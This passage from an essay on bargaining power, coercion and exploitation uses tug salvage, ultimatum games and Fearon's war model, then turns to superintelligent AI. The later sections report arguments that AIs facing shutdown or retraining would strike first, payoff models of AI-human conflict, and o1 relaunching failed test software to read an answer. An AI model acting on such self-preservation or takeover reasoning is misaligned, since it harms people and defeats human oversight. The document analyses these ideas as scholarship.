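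The argument that the power to refuse protects the weaker party needs a factual baseline. It must compare refusing with what would have happened if the stronger party had stayed away, rather than with what usually happens. The slave's case then poses no difficulty for the argument, because without the owner there would be no beating, so refusing leaves the slave worse off than if the owner had stayed away. It is harder to decide when the stronger party's imagined absence should begin.

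### Alternatives removed beforehand

The buyer's power to refuse protects it against losing from the seller's offer, but not against what the seller did before making it. Suppose a rival has offered the buyer a standard machine for 60, which would give the buyer a gain of 40. Before the buyer can accept, the seller buys the rival's entire stock, then offers its own machine, with early delivery, for 125. The buyer accepts and gains 5. It would have gained nothing without the seller's offer, but it would have gained 40 if the seller had never been involved.

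In Zimmerman's account, whether an offer is coercive depends on this kind of prior interference. In one of his examples, factory owner A kidnaps a man and abandons him on an island where all the jobs are bad. The next day, A offers him one of these jobs as an alternative to starving. B, who owns the island's other factory and had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Both offers improve the man's situation compared with starving. Zimmerman held that both owners exploit him but only A coerces him, because A prevents him from being in a situation he would strongly prefer. That situation must have been really possible, such as being back on the mainland.

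Zimmerman applied the same test to monopoly. A trader who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an infected patient an outrageous price coerces the patient. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's supply, the same price would be exploitative but not coercive. Zimmerman was less sure about a case that an editor put to him. Someone steals a car and comes to depend on it for his living. Years later the owner takes it back, then offers it to the thief in return for a disagreeable task. The owner has taken away the situation the thief preferred, so the offer seems to count as coercive under this test, even though the owner had every right to the car. Defenders of a moral baseline can simply say that the offer isn't coercive because the thief had no claim to the car.

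The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the dispute over whether offers can coerce may be largely verbal, because any coercion in the island case lies in A's earlier actions. Joan McGregor went further than Zimmerman and argued that the origin of the weaker party's position doesn't matter. In her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one when the weaker one depends on it, it can influence whether some serious evil happens to the weaker one, and it takes advantage of this. On that account, B coerces the man too. The reassuring argument fails for A but is compatible with B's offer, whatever we call it, because the man would have been worse off if B had stayed away.

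### When the weaker party misjudges the deal

Even a party that loses nothing by refusing can accept a bad deal by mistake, for example because it was deceived. A seller that knows a machine will be worth only 50 to the buyer can claim it will be worth 130, sell it for 100, and leave the buyer 50 worse off. A party can also be deceived about what will happen if it refuses. Zimmerman describes a prosecutor with a weak case who brings a serious charge to frighten the defendant into pleading guilty to a lesser one. The plea looks better than refusing only because the defendant doesn't know how weak the case is.

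Manipulation can succeed even when every stated fact is true. A seller might keep a tired buyer talking until two in the morning, or play on the buyer's fear of looking foolish in front of a colleague. These tactics impair or bypass the buyer's judgment. The weaker party can also misjudge a deal when the stronger party has done nothing to cause the error. A buyer may overestimate demand for its own product. Some of the weaker AI models accepted contracts that lost money, even though they had the figures they needed to reject them.

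A stronger party can avoid taking advantage of such errors by holding itself to a stricter standard than actual acceptance, which means only that the other side agreed. Informed acceptance means that the other side would still agree if it knew the relevant facts. Reasonable acceptance means that someone with the other side's aims would agree after considering those facts with ordinary care.

| Case | Actual | Informed | Reasonable |
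|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer knows of a fault and gets a discount that covers it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The seller conceals the fault and charges the full price | Yes | No | No |
| The buyer knows of the fault but, worn down by hours of pressure, pays more than the machine is worth to it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The buyer pays 138 to avoid a credible threat of a shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These standards correct for mistakes about a choice, but the threatened buyer in the last row has made no mistake. A rule that a representative may seek only terms the other side would reasonably accept would therefore still allow extortion, unless it also limited what the representative may do to the other side's alternatives.

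Whether acceptance is informed also depends on which facts the buyer must know. A buyer that pays 125 might have refused if it had known that the seller would take 75. If the buyer must know the seller's lowest price, almost no hard bargain involves informed acceptance, but a purchase at 125 can qualify if the buyer need only know what the deal is worth to it. The reassuring argument requires only this narrower knowledge, because it concerns whether the buyer gains, not how much more it could have gained.

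A standard of reasonable acceptance carries a different risk, that the stronger party will substitute its own opinion for the other side's. The standard therefore has to start from the other side's actual aims. A collector, for example, may want a machine that any sensible manufacturer would scrap. The other side's actual agreement should still be required as well, because people sometimes refuse terms that would leave them better off, and their willingness to do so can protect them.

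### Refusing gains that seem unfair

A responder who would accept any gain can expect almost nothing in an ultimatum game, but real proposers offer much more. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered an average of 40.4% of the money. Responders rejected an average of 16.2% of offers, even though a rejection left both players with nothing.

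*Social preferences across different populations* (2017) reports that most responders reject offers of 20% or less. If the players are dividing 60 and more than half of responders refuse 12, a proposer who offers 12 earns less than 24 on average. A proposer who offers 24 would earn 30 on average even if one responder in six refused. Because many responders will give up a low offer, proposers can earn more by making a higher one.

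Some proposers may simply want to be fair. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, people still give away an average of 28.3%, according to a meta-analysis by Engel cited in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019). The average offer in the ultimatum game is about 12 percentage points higher. This difference is only a rough estimate of how much the power to refuse adds, because the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

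The power to refuse protects the weaker party more in some societies than in others. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, found that most people in two Fijian villages accepted even an offer of nothing. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which only just over half of Kenyan farmers accepted an offer of 30%. The farmers were more likely than American students to reject unfair offers.

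Refusal also costs more as the sums grow. The median amount at stake in Oosterbeek and colleagues' data was only $10. For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the game in villages in north-east India with stakes ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about $0.41 to $410. They designed it to encourage low offers, which might otherwise have been too rare to study. Responders were less likely to reject the same percentage when the stakes were high. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the study, the highest stake was about a year's income, and responders rejected only one of 24 offers at that level, compared with more than a quarter when the stake was about a month's income.

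Twenty-four offers are too few to establish that refusals almost disappear. Even if responders refused 15% of the time, about 10% of samples this size would contain at most one refusal. But other evidence also suggests that refusals become less common as stakes rise. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1999), Indonesian participants played for up to three times their average monthly spending, and responders became more willing to accept a given percentage. This makes sense, because a responder who turns down a fifth of a year's income gives up more than two months' pay to punish a stranger.

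Proposers do not seem to take full advantage of this. Larney and colleagues combined studies that varied the stakes and found almost no effect on the percentage offered in the ultimatum game. They suggest that proposers become more cautious when they have more to lose from a refusal. That caution helps responders, but a stronger party that could accurately predict what they would accept would have less reason to be cautious. The stakes may also be high for only one side. If a sale is routine for the seller but decides whether the buyer stays in business, the buyer has much more to lose by refusing.

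Repeated dealing can restore some of the weaker party's power. A buyer offered 12 of the 60 every month can refuse once, at a cost of 12. If the seller responds by offering 24 from then on, the buyer recovers its loss the following month and is 12 better off every month after that. Refusing then makes sense even for a buyer that cares only about money. Abreu and Pearce describe earlier models in which each side may be stubborn and can harm the other only by withholding agreement. In these models, as the chance of real stubbornness shrinks, the outcome approaches Nash's original solution, which in the machine sale is 30 each.

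But this protection requires the buyer to survive the first refusal and the seller to deal with the same buyer again. A large retailer negotiates constantly, while each of its customers may buy only once. For this kind of relationship, Abreu and Pearce cite Fudenberg and Levine's result that a sufficiently patient party facing a series of one-time partners can get about as much as if it had publicly committed itself to its best strategy. Repetition then helps the party that is always present, and gives it a reason to carry out its threats, since each partner can learn how it treated the last one.

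### What the power to refuse guarantees

A narrower version of the reassuring argument survives. A deal will leave the weaker party at least as well off as if the stronger party had stayed away, provided that:

- the stronger party cannot impose terms or take what it wants without agreement;
- refusing leaves the weaker party with at least what it would have had if the stronger party had never intervened, including any alternatives the stronger party could have removed;
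- whoever accepts for the weaker party acts in its interests, and understands both the deal and the consequences of refusing well enough not to accept a loss.

The power to refuse doesn't create any of these conditions. Property law, bans on extortion, competition law and rules against fraud help secure them, but these laws are least reliable where the stronger party can evade enforcement or influence the rules.

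The guarantee also concerns what the weaker party could expect when it agreed, so a sound purchase may still turn out badly if the market for the buyer's product collapses. The guarantee sets only a minimum. A seller that makes no threats, hides nothing and does not interfere with its rivals can still charge 129 for early delivery if the buyer has no better alternative and will accept any gain, which leaves the buyer with 1 of the surplus of 60. To get more, the buyer needs another supplier, a credible willingness to walk away, or a seller that chooses to ask for less.

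## When the stronger party can take instead of trade

A seller's right to refuse is worth little if the buyer can drive off with the machine. In the original sale, the machine was worth 100 to the buyer, and the lowest price it could hope for was 60. The buyer does better by stealing the machine if theft costs it less than 60. Whether a much stronger party bargains at all depends on how much it would lose by taking, including any later trade.

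### An economy based on strength

Economists usually assume that people own things and exchange them only by consent. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) replaces ownership with a ranking of people by strength. Everyone knows the ranking, a stronger person can take anything a weaker one has, and taking costs nothing. Each person can consume only a limited amount. The economy is in a "jungle equilibrium" when nobody wants anything that is unclaimed or held by someone weaker. It can reach this equilibrium if the strongest person chooses first, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on.

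In one of their examples, people compete for houses, and each can use only one. Suppose Ann is stronger than Bob, and Bob is stronger than Cal. The table compares the jungle with a market in which each of them starts out owning a house.

| | Order of preference | House in the jungle | House owned before trading | House after trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hill, lake, road | Hill | Road | Road |
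| Bob | Lake, hill, road | Lake | Hill | Lake |
| Cal | Hill, lake, road | Road | Lake | Hill |

In the market, Bob and Cal swap houses, and Ann keeps the one by the road because neither of them wants it. In the jungle, Ann takes the house on the hill, and Cal gets the one that nobody stronger wants. Both outcomes are on the Pareto frontier, so even in the jungle, Cal could do better only if Ann or Bob did worse. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the same holds for divisible goods under standard assumptions about preferences.

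Economists often praise competitive markets for being efficient in this sense, and Rubinstein described the jungle model as partly an attempt to expose that rhetoric. He asked lecture audiences to imagine an introductory economics course at the "University of the Jungle". In his view, whether we approve of either system depends on what we think of its initial distribution of wealth (in the market) or power (in the jungle).

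The result leaves out several things that matter to a strong party. If appetites had no limit, the strongest person would take everything. If using force took effort or resources, some thefts would not be worthwhile. The basic model also starts with a fixed stock of goods, so nobody stops producing for fear of theft. Piccione doubted that the outcome would generally stay efficient if people had to make the goods. The strongest person might choose a production method that wastes materials others need, because she loses nothing from the waste.

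Power in the model need not be physical. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a book chapter with the same title, count seniority, rhetoric and charm as forms of power. A negotiator who could talk anyone into anything would rank as the most powerful without using force.

### Settlements that both sides prefer to fighting

Using force harms both sides, so both have a reason to settle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the damage.

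Suppose two sides dispute a prize of 100. The stronger side has an 80% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. The stronger side can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from war, and the weaker side 20 − 10 = 10. Both therefore prefer to settle if the stronger side's share is between 70 and 90, which leaves the weaker side between 10 and 30. The range is 20 wide because a settlement saves the two sides 20 in fighting costs.

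In general, if the stronger side wins with probability *p*, and war costs it a fraction *c*₁ of the prize and the weaker side a fraction *c*₂, both sides prefer a settlement to war when the stronger side's share is between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. Fearon's argument requires that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize. He thought few disputes were truly indivisible, because the parties can usually add money or other issues. They can also use a lottery, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts among families.

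The weaker side may still get little from a settlement. Its share shrinks as the stronger side becomes more certain of winning a fight and would lose less in it.

| Stronger side's chance of victory | Stronger side's cost of fighting | Most it would leave the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 30 |
| 95% | 5 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The weaker side's own losses do not appear in the table because they don't increase what the stronger side would concede. They only make the weaker side willing to accept less. Its protection comes from its chance of winning and the damage it can do to the stronger side.

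All these settlements are Pareto improvements on war, but if the weaker side held the whole prize before the dispute, it loses at least 70 in the first case and everything in the last. It is better off than if it had fought and much worse off than if the stronger side had stayed away.

### Why the sides may fight anyway

Two sides can fail to reach a settlement even when one exists that would leave both better off than war. If the weaker side wrongly believes that it has a 50% chance of victory, it expects 40 from war and refuses 30, the most the stronger side would concede. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and can spoil its plans by revealing them. In Fearon's example, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his forces attacked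 at once. The Japanese could not explain their estimate to the Russians without giving away the plan of attack.

Even when both sides agree on the odds, one may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the prize yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war costs each side 10 and decides who gets all of the prize from then on. One side has an 80% chance of winning this year, but its rival is growing stronger and will have an 80% chance next year. If they fight now, the declining side can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 and the rising side 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would do better by splitting the prize 80–20 in both years, which would give them 160 and 40.

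But next year the rising side could demand 90, and the declining side would have to accept the remaining 10. Even if the rising side gave up the whole 100 this year, the declining side would get only 110 in total, so it does better to attack now. Fearon emphasised that the declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and need not fear being attacked. He thought worries of this kind about Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. A rising side can sometimes prevent the war by limiting its own growth or handing over part of what makes it stronger.

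The same problem can arise when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland to cede some small islands. Finland refused, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use his stronger position to demand more, and the Winter War followed.

A large advantage from striking first can also make every settlement unstable. Suppose the stronger side in the original dispute wins 95% of the time if it attacks first and 65% if it is attacked. It will refrain from attacking first only if it gets at least 85, and the weaker side will refrain only if the stronger side gets no more than 75, so no settlement satisfies both. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubted that this problem often causes wars by itself, and thought it more often makes other disputes harder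 to settle.

### When the poorer side gains from conflict

The discussion so far has assumed fixed odds of victory. If each side can choose how many resources to devote to fighting, the weaker one may do surprisingly well. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

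A simple contest shows how this can happen. A rich side has 70 units of resources and a poor side has 30. Each unit can either produce one unit of output or go into fighting, and the two sides divide the total output in proportion to their fighting effort. In equilibrium, each side puts 25 units into fighting. The rich side produces 45 and the poor side 5, and each gets half of the 50. Neither would gain by moving another unit into fighting, because it would win about 0.5 more output from its larger share but lose 0.5, its half of the unit no longer produced.

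The poor side's share of the wealth rises from 30% to 50%, although both sides end up with less than they started with. The rich side produces nine times as much as the poor side but has the same income. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue more generally that conflict can distort comparative advantage, let power determine prices, and even cause pay to fall as productivity rises.

Hirshleifer found that the paradox disappears when conflict is decisive enough that a modest lead in effort wins most of the prize. The simple contest model also assumes that a unit of effort is equally effective on both sides. Under that assumption, a poor but determined group can resist a rich one, but its determination will not help much if the other side's weapons or plans are a thousand times as effective.

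### What comparative advantage shows

The economist David Ricardo gave a different reason for optimism about unequal parties. Even if one country is better at producing everything, both countries can gain from trade when each specialises in the goods it gives up the least to produce. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

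| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each extra hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both countries therefore benefit from any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog.

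The argument from comparative advantage compares trade with isolation, not with conquest. Suppose that with Sylvania's land, Freedonia could make its own food in 15 hours, and that holding the land took another 5 hours of soldiers' work. Conquest would then take Freedonia 20 hours, compared with 25 for trade. The arithmetic of comparative advantage would still be correct, but Freedonia would have no selfish reason to stop at trade. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the land could be worth more to the settlers than anything its inhabitants would sell them.

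Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. A horse still has a comparative advantage in some tasks once lorries are available, but if it eats hay worth 10 a day and its work is now worth only 8, its owner loses money by keeping it.

### Trade with far more capable machines

These limits are central to the debate over whether AI systems much more capable than humans would trade with us. Sceptics often remark that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that this is because we can't communicate with them. Ants could clean pipes, chase away other insects or look for leaks inside walls, and we could not get most of these services by force. She estimates that a colony of a million could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. Even a simple deal in which ants left a house in return for a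 plate of honey would benefit both species.

Grace argues that the main obstacle to trading with ants, our inability to communicate with them, would not apply between AI systems and humans. But she concedes that humans may at some point be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us, because ants can do many things we can't. Horses are a harder case for her argument, because people could direct them well enough to use them for almost everything and still replaced them when something better came along.

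Some of the agreements she has in mind would also protect the weaker party poorly. In one, the ants leave and we don't kill them. This is better for the ants than extermination and cheaper for us, but leaves them worse off than if nobody had built the house.

Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligences, AI systems far beyond human ability, would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. For a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the loss wouldn't give the superintelligence a reason to accept it. Humans couldn't rely on trading for the sunlight either, because a superintelligence would probably get more value from using the light itself than from anything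 humans could make with it.

The argument applies only to an AI that places no value on humans, as Yudkowsky says. One that cared about us even slightly could easily spare the sunlight. The argument also assumes an AI that would use all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep building whatever is most profitable, and that training AI on hard problems makes it persistent. He cites a security test in which the target software failed to start, and OpenAI's o1 found a way to launch a new copy of it and read the answer. The test is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but weaker evidence that an AI would seek to use all the Sun's energy.

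Fearon's reasoning suggests another gap. If the sunlight is worth so little to a superintelligence, a tiny expected loss from conflict could be enough to make it leave Earth alone. But it would gain from taking the light for as long as the Sun shone, so the losses from a single battle would have to outweigh that entire gain. Humans would need a lasting ability to do damage, and a sufficiently capable AI might be able to remove that ability first.

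### Rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein focus on AIs that are not yet so dominant. These "moderate-power" AIs have goals that conflict with ours and some chance of defeating us, but would run a real risk by trying. Under current law such an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, so the AI has reason to strike first, and humans have reason to expect this. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs.

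| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma in this model, so both sides attack and end up with payoffs of 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, since they already expect humans to shut them down.

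Salib and Goldstein think banning the deletion of AIs would not reliably help either. Suppose the ban raises the payoff of an AI that obeys exploitative owners from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by rebelling, which would bring it 1,000, and humans still prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone, which would bring them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 to humans before the ban, no such ban could work. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, so they would do better by leaving the AIs alone. And because the protection lowers humans' payoff, AIs would expect them to withdraw it, especially if humans feared that the AIs were growing stronger.

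Humans and AIs could not solve the problem with a peace contract, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. They could, however, enforce smaller contracts, such as one that trades computing time for a medical treatment. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can. Each exchange would add a little value, and a side that attacked would lose the value of all future exchanges.

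If future trade is worth 2,500 to each side, peace brings each side 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack, so neither has reason to break it. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, because it then gets 1,000 instead of 0. Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side cooperates if it trusts the other to do so. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell also suggested an assurance game as a model of relations between humans and AI, but argues that a game in which each side moves only once is too simple. Fearon thought two states could easily solve an assurance game by communicating, but that is less obvious when one side can't tell whether the other's reassurances are sincere.

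The proposal depends on humans continuing to have something valuable to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, partly because of comparative advantage. But if an AI could use the land and energy that sustain humans to produce more than it gets from them in trade, it would no longer gain more from peace than from attacking. AIs with property rights could also save and invest until they had little to fear from a conflict. Salib and Goldstein reply that their proposed rights are likely to be beneficial where they have any effect, and that AIs with something to lose would respond to fines and other penalties. They accept that law can do little about an AI that could reliably overpower humanity.

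Another objection is that rights for AI would outlaw the off-switch that humans might need in an emergency. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts could balance an AI's rights against human safety, as they routinely balance people's conflicting rights. The protections for AIs would need to be strong enough to substantially reduce their reason to strike first, but not so strong that they could prevent humans from acting in time.

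*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing resources they need to exist. It considers the objection that a superintelligence might abandon the arrangement once its rights were secure, and replies in part that AIs would want the law to protect them from one another. That gives them a reason to maintain some legal order, but they might be able to maintain one that protects only AIs.

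### What keeps a stronger party trading

A buyer that could take the machine for less than 60 might still choose to pay for it. The most direct reason is an enforceable law. A thief with a 90% chance of having to pay 100 in compensation can expect to lose 90 on average, in addition to any other expenses. The law deters the buyer only if a court can compel it to pay, which is why law restrains a large company more easily than an army.

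The weaker party can also make taking less worthwhile by resisting, or by ensuring that what is taken would lose its value in a fight. For example, a seller that would lose a fight over a machine can still deter the buyer from seizing it if the seller can lock the machine's software.

Suppose the buyer needs a new machine every year and gains 20 from each purchase. If a gain next year is worth 90% as much as the same gain now, the whole series of purchases is worth 200, twice the 100 it would get by stealing one machine and ending the relationship. Some things, such as honest advice, careful work and new ideas, are also hard to take. But force can obtain labour as well as goods. Rubinstein pointed to the long history of slavery in reply to the idea that labour is an exception to the rule of the jungle. The weaker party's cooperation protects it best when the stronger party can't easily check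 the work or replace the worker.

A reputation for taking can drive away other suppliers or lead them to arm themselves. This matters to the stronger party only if it will need people who know what it did. Reputation also matters to weaker parties. Fearon notes that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subdue.

Finally, a party that is stronger today may not be stronger later. Suppose each theft gains the stronger party 30 and costs the weaker one 40. A party that doesn't know which it will be gains from a rule against theft if its chance of being the weaker one is above 3/7, or about 43%. In a related model, *From Jungle to Civilized Economy* (Schwarz, 2019) explores how an economy based on exchange could develop from a jungle where strength is uncertain. But expecting to become weaker encourages restraint only if the rule will still hold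 after power has shifted, and is otherwise a reason to take now.

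## Can a deal that benefits both sides be exploitative?

A stronger party that trades instead of taking may still set harsh terms. In the early 1900s, the ship Port Caledonia broke loose during a storm in the Welsh harbour of Holyhead and drifted towards another ship, the Anna. The Port Caledonia's master called for a tug. According to *Uber v. Heller and Unconscionability* (2020), a post on a Canadian law blog, the answer was "£1,000 or no rope". He protested, then agreed. A court later cut the fee to £200.

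The tug had not set the ship adrift, and nobody lied about the tow or the price. Suppose a collision would have cost the ship's owners £10,000 and the tow cost the tug £20. At a fee of £1,000, the owners would have gained £9,000 and the tug £980. The ship's master knew when he agreed that the owners would be far better off with the tow than without it, but the court still thought the bargain unjust.

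### Unfair advantage and unequal shares

In moral philosophy, to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, which leaves both parties better off. An exploiter may also coerce or deceive, but the tug did neither on most accounts of coercion, since it only declined to help a ship that was already in danger. Hard bargaining is not always exploitative. For example, a seller does nothing unfair by holding out for a few pounds more from a buyer who has other suppliers.

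Mutually beneficial exploitation makes its victim worse off only by comparison with a fair deal. If £200 was a fair fee, the ship's owners were £800 worse off than they should have been. To call the tow exploitative, we therefore need some idea of what a fair fee would be.

An equal split of the surplus is a poor test of whether a deal is fair. It might explain what is wrong when an employer keeps $7 of an $8 surplus from each hour's work because the worker has nowhere else to go. But it gives the wrong result for the tug, which got less than 10% of the surplus. An equal split would have raised its fee to £5,010. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point with a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus, so by this measure she is exploiting the seller.

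### The non-worseness claim

The tug's master could reply that he might have stayed in his berth, and that the ship would then have been worse off. Alan Wertheimer, whose moral baseline for coercion came up earlier, called the principle behind this reply the non-worseness claim. Applied to the tug, the argument runs as follows:

1. The tug is entitled to refuse to deal with the ship at all.
2. The harsh deal is better for the ship than no deal, its master agrees to it, and it harms nobody else.
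3. A deal that benefits both parties, has their consent and harms nobody else cannot be morally worse than refusing to deal.

Therefore, towing the ship for £1,000 is no worse than leaving it to drift. If leaving it is permissible, it is hard to see how the tow could be wrong.

*Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) notes that the claim conflicts with common judgments about sweatshops. A clothing company that employs poor people abroad at very low wages may do more for them than one that employs none of them, yet critics condemn only the first.

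The first premise is doubtful for a ship in danger. If the crew might drown, most people would say that a nearby tug has a duty to help. Someone who agrees can accept the rest of the argument and conclude that refusing is worse than it looked, rather than that the harsh deal is better. This reply is less persuasive for the clothing company, since few people think every firm has a duty to open a factory in a poor country.

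Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the third premise. One reason is that it compares the harsh deal only with no deal, when the tug's captain could also have offered a tow for £200. Joe Horton has discussed rescues with a similar structure. Suppose two children are trapped in a collapsing building, and a passer-by can save one or both at the same grave risk to herself. She may be entitled to stay outside. But if she goes in, it seems wrong to bring out only one child when she could bring out both at no extra risk, even though saving one is better than saving neither.

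This answer implies that towing for £1,000 is wrong but staying in the berth is not. A tug master who won't accept less can therefore avoid doing wrong by letting the ship drift, which is the worst result for its owners. One response to this problem is that an outsider who cannot get him to lower his fee should let him charge it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* raises this possibility for sweatshops, arguing that we may sometimes have to allow wrongdoing to do more good.

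*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that the weaker party's consent is morally valid in many standard examples of exploitation, and that many of these deals are therefore not wrong if valid consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A patient who will die without an operation can still consent to it, so having no good alternative doesn't by itself invalidate consent. But this consent doesn't settle whether the surgeon may charge ten times the usual fee. A patient who can get the operation only by agreeing to that fee has not clearly given up the right to complain about it.

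### What would make the fee unfair

In his 1996 book on exploitation, Wertheimer judges whether a price is fair by comparing it with what the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, without undue pressure or unequal information. John Locke used a similar test in a 1661 tract. He argued that a merchant could justly charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near-famine than in Ostend, because the market price was higher there. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a distressed ship £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100.

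On Wertheimer's test, the tug's owners could charge what they would get if several tugs were competing for the job. That price depends on facts the ship's master can't see. Suppose keeping a tug ready in the harbour costs £900 a year, each rescue costs another £20, and there are five rescues a year. The owners have to charge £200 per rescue to cover their costs, so £1,000 is far above the competitive price. If there is only one rescue a year, they have to charge £920, and £1,000 is slightly above the competitive price.

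Ordinary towing rates are a rough guide to a fair fee for a rescue. *Rescue Tows, Disparity and Disproportionality in Salvage Awards* describes a ship whose engine fails a hundred miles offshore, with no danger of sinking or running aground. Its owner may be able to hire a tug at commercial rates. A fair fee would be higher in a storm, because the tug takes more risk.

A fair price is hard to know, so many ordinary trades are probably somewhat unfair, though no one can tell which side gained too much. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson therefore argues that an unfair gain is exploitative only if the party who gains believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other. A tug master who usually charges £200 but asks for £1,000 when he sees a ship near rocks would meet this condition, while one who overcharges because he misjudged his annual costs might not.

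Wertheimer's test also excludes some pressure that seems harmless. A customer who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, but the seller does not wrong her. Mikhail Valdman handles this case better in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, where he argues that the deepest wrong in exploitation is breaching a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who cannot, or cannot reasonably, refuse. The hungry customer can wait until dinner, but the ship's master could not reasonably refuse a tow, so the tug's operator had a duty to limit the fee.

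Valdman's duty still requires a way to decide what is excessive, and a competitive price is an obvious candidate. If we use it, the two accounts differ mainly over whom they protect. Suppose a rich man sells his yacht to another rich man for much less than it would fetch elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats such a sale as possibly unfair, though less troubling than a similar deal with a poor person. On Valdman's account, it would not be wrongful exploitation if the seller could easily have kept the yacht. *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) examines this part of his theory, asking how vulnerable someone must be to count as wrongfully exploited.

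A duty to be lenient with people in trouble can also encourage carelessness. If shipowners know that rescuers must charge moderate fees, they have less reason to buy strong mooring cables. Still, it seems too harsh to say that a careless owner has no complaint about a high fee if it takes everything he owns. A compromise is to let the tug charge a careless owner more, within limits.

Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is wrong because it involves domination. On his view, A exploits B when A enriches himself by getting B to treat A's power over B as a reason to comply, even if the terms are fair. The ship's master agreed because the tug had power over the fate of his ship. But he would have agreed to £200 for the same reason, so domination alone does not explain why £1,000 is worse. Richard Arneson similarly objects that using someone's vulnerability for gain is hard to fault if the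 terms are fair.

In other theories, whether a deal is exploitative depends on the injustice behind it. Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation occurs when an earlier injustice causes one party to gain more, and the other less, than they otherwise would have. If an employer can pay workers $2 an hour because someone unjustly deprived them of other jobs, the employer exploits them. The same wage is not exploitative if the workers' skills are simply worth little. John Roemer applies a related idea to whole classes, asking whether workers would be better off, and capitalists worse off, if the workers withdrew from the economy with an equal share of its productive property.

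These theories explain better than Wertheimer's test why sweatshop wages may be objectionable even at the market rate. But they seem to imply that the tug does not exploit anyone, because a storm is not an injustice. A defender could reply that the tug's refusal to help would be unjust, but this again requires rejecting the first premise of the non-worseness argument.

Valdman's duty, combined with a competitive price, gives the most convincing account of the tow case. It explains why the size of the fee matters, why the ship's danger matters, and why the tug's operator can be at fault without having caused that danger.

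### The case for allowing harsh deals

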